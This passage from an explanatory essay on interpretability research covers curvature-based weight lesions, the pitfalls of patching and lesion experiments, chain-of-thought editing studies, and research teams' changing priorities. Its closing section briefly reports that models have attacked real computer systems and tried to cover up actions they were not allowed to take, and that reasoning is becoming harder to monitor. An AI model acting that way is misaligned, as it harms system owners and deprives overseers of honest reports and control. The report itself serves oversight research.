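In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire divided the network by its weights instead of its activations. They started from the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. The loss has high *curvature* in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise steeply.

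A passage that the model has memorised word for word depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage has high curvature. But each memorised passage depends on different directions in weight space. Suppose one direction matters to each of 100 texts, with a curvature of 1, and another matters to only one of them, with a curvature of 20. Their average curvatures over the 100 texts are 1 and 0.2. Averaged over many texts, the directions for memorised passages should therefore have low curvature, and those for widely shared skills should have high curvature.

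The researchers split the weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer into components:

W = sum of c · u vᵀ

curvature of a component ≈ λ · μ

Here v is a pattern in the layer's input, and μ measures how strongly it occurs in ordinary text. The vector u is a pattern in the layer's output, λ measures how much the loss responds to changes along u, and c is the strength of the connection between v and u. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

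The last column of the table gives results for a different edit, which trains a mask on individual weights to stop the model reciting particular passages. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Intact | Low-curvature components removed | Comparison edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
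| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Deductions about seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Boolean expressions (*and*, *or*, *not*) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Arithmetic behaved more like memory than logic. Arithmetic scores fell even more than scores for recalling facts, while scores on most of the logic tasks stayed the same or improved. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because multi-step arithmetic and deductions about seven objects started from similar scores.

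In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original model until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. It chose the right operations but carried one out incorrectly. This would be good evidence that the control of a solution is separate from its arithmetic if it were typical, but Merullo and colleagues note that some of the edited model's other solutions differed more from the original model's.

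The study has no random lesion. The comparison edit partly makes up for this, since it damaged the prediction of ordinary text about as much but lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points. The study also didn't try the reverse lesion, removing the high-curvature components, which should harm logic and spare recitation. But those components serve so many kinds of text that removing them might well harm every ability.

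The result also does not prove that the model has memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature components could be precise mechanisms that the model uses on few texts. The adder in Llama-3.1-8B would fit that description, because it is small and exact but works for many pairs of numbers.

### How an intervention can give the wrong answer

Lesion and patching experiments can miss a part that matters or implicate one that doesn't. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on both kinds of error.

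A part can seem unimportant because other components compensate for its loss. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "21", and a backup head adds nothing while A is working but adds 2.1 once an experimenter removes A. Removing A then lowers the logit by only 0.9, while removing both heads lowers it by the full 3.

Compensation can create a false dissociation. In the invented table above, part A might normally serve both arithmetic and logic. If the model has a backup for logic but not for arithmetic, removing A will hurt only arithmetic, so A will appear to serve only arithmetic.

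The opposite error occurs when a patch activates a *dormant pathway*, a connection that could affect the output but normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this error. It can occur in a network with only three neurons. The first neuron holds the number but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if it weren't. The third holds the number and passes it to the output.

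| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Run with 21 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Run with 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| First run, patched | 22.5 | 1.5 | 21 | 24 |

The experimenter copies only the component along one direction, an equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 3 in neuron 1, and the patch spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 1.5 to each. Neuron 2 then adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the output, raising it from 21 to 24. The unpatched network uses only neuron 3, so the patch is misleading when it seems to prove that this direction stores the number.

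Even accurate interventions may fail to single out one explanation, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four internal units, and it outputs 1 when their weighted total is above 0.25:

total = ½(A or B) − ½(A and B) + ½(A and not B) + ½(B and not A)

The first two units can do the task alone, and so can the last two. Each pair's total is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1 and zero otherwise. One experimenter could report that the network checks for "at least one, but not both", and another could report that it looks for each of the two permitted cases. Both would have a perfectly accurate circuit. Méloux and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) searched small networks trained on logic functions like this one and found many such circuits, each open to several interpretations.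 The two largely separate circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest that the problem also arises in language models.

The last difficulty concerns the mapping between a network and the algorithm it supposedly runs. To test whether a layer stores the 21 in (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, an experimenter needs a rule for reading the value from the activations and replacing it with another. Suppose the layer holds only the inputs, 4 and 17. A sufficiently flexible rule can add them itself and return 21. To change the value to 22, it can replace the 4 with a 5. The network then answers 51, as predicted, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the layer stores the sum, which the network only computes later.

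*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that under fairly general conditions an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights, for the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. The mappings passed the test perfectly, although the models could not do the task.

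### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, found that editing a written step can change whether a model relies on it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, pairs of three-digit numbers to add. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers put 256 such solutions into a standard form and changed one number in a step, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30".

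If the model uses the written numbers, it should continue with 641. Across the steps tested, it gave the answer implied by the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the sum it had already written, it gave the original answer about half the time.

The researchers then let the model continue freely and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it followed the error through to a wrong answer. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but gave the right answer. In the remaining 10%, it added a step that made the error harmless. For example, when the task was 252 + 175 and the altered text began "252 + 500", the model continued with "- 325", which gives the correct total of 427.

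These results could mean that the model often doesn't use the steps it writes, but Kang and colleagues suspected that it normally uses them and stops when it detects something wrong. To test this on one step, they recorded attention patterns from unedited solutions to 20 other problems and imposed them on the edited solutions, which was possible because all the solutions had the same format. The model could still read the altered number, but its attention heads could no longer shift to other parts of the text.

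| Attention during the edited step | Answer implied by the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited solutions | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from other edited solutions | 14.7% |

The last row, the control, shows that fixing the attention alone didn't make the model follow the edit, so the difference must come from where the heads attend in an unedited solution. The edit apparently shifts their attention elsewhere, which makes the step seem less important than it normally is.

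When researchers patched an altered number into the same step at different layers, the model mostly followed it if they inserted it between layers 5 and 19, but not if they inserted it earlier or later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for errors. An edit in the middle layers would come too late for that check but early enough to affect the answer.

The effect was weaker at most of the other steps, and three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may not need written steps. Still, the finding complicates the interpretation of the earlier experiments on altered text. When Gemma-2-9B recovered from nearly every edit on GSM8K, it may have had another way to get the value and used it only because of the edit. A model can therefore recover from an edit to a step that it normally uses.

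### Ruling out misleading results

The most basic precaution is to test on *held-out prompts*, which played no role in finding the part. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they removed their logic heads and measured accuracy on separate benchmarks. Held-out prompts also reveal when a mapping has merely memorised which activation goes with which value, but not when it has learned to add, because it will then add new numbers correctly too.

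An experimenter can catch that case by fitting the same mapping to a network with random weights. If the mapping does equally well there, the result isn't evidence about the trained network. A linear mapping is safer than a flexible one, but it could still read 21 from a layer that holds only 4 and 17, because a sum is a linear function of its inputs.

In a lesion experiment, the baseline has to resemble the lesioned part in everything except its supposed function. Nguyen and colleagues matched their random heads by layer for this reason. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends AlKhamissi and colleagues' approach to 16 models and compares the selected units with both random units and the least active ones. Neither comparison controls for outlier units, which are neither typical nor inactive.

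Clamping, or holding one part at its normal value while changing another, can show which route an effect takes. In the three-neuron network, clamping neuron 2 at zero would cancel the patch's effect and show that the patch had used a dormant pathway. Gurnee and colleagues clamped the J-space in the same way, and Kang and colleagues clamped attention patterns by fixing them. Clamping can itself put the network in an unusual state, so Kang and colleagues needed their control with patterns from edited solutions.

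Agreement between independent methods is useful evidence because they tend to fail in different ways. The Jacobian lens and a patching method that didn't use it found the 21 and the 42 in the same places in Claude Opus 4.5. The patches were differences between averages, so no fitted mapping could have done the arithmetic.

Removing language units damaged all ten models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested, so the result is unlikely to be luck in one network. It could still reflect a flaw in the method. If the method selects outliers, for example, it could do so in every model. The search for reasoning units worked in only three models, so that result did not replicate consistently.

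None of these precautions makes up for a missing half of a double dissociation. Removing the J-space hurt two-step reasoning far more than simple recall, but no matching lesion has hurt simple recall far more than two-step reasoning. The attention heads that Dutta and colleagues found in Llama-2 overlapped so much between subtasks that there were no two separate sets of heads to remove.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

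On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main aim of fully understanding a network by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model works out more of its answer internally, people who read only the text will miss more of what it does.

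Lindsey also cites a growing need to explain specific incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the context influenced its decision, but they don't need a complete list of the model's parts.

The team now works on monitoring models' activations for misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in the text, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, including work that describes them at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

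Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Lindsey's reasons are about what will be useful soon, so the announcement is not evidence that models lack separate parts. But one of the largest groups working on complete decomposition now prioritizes other work.

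Some researchers have recently become more optimistic about finding the parts. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual neurons in the feed-forward layers are sparsely active, have short descriptions and behave predictably. Cammarata argues in a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The essay's main example is an older image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

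If this holds for language models, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the dispute over whether sparse autoencoders find real reasoning features. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and it concerns whether the parts can be described, not whether they can be separated. A neuron with a clear description may still serve many tasks, and some that Tigges and colleagues studied respond to more than one thing. One usually responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. To show that such neurons form separate parts, researchers would still have to remove groups of them and measure which abilities remain.
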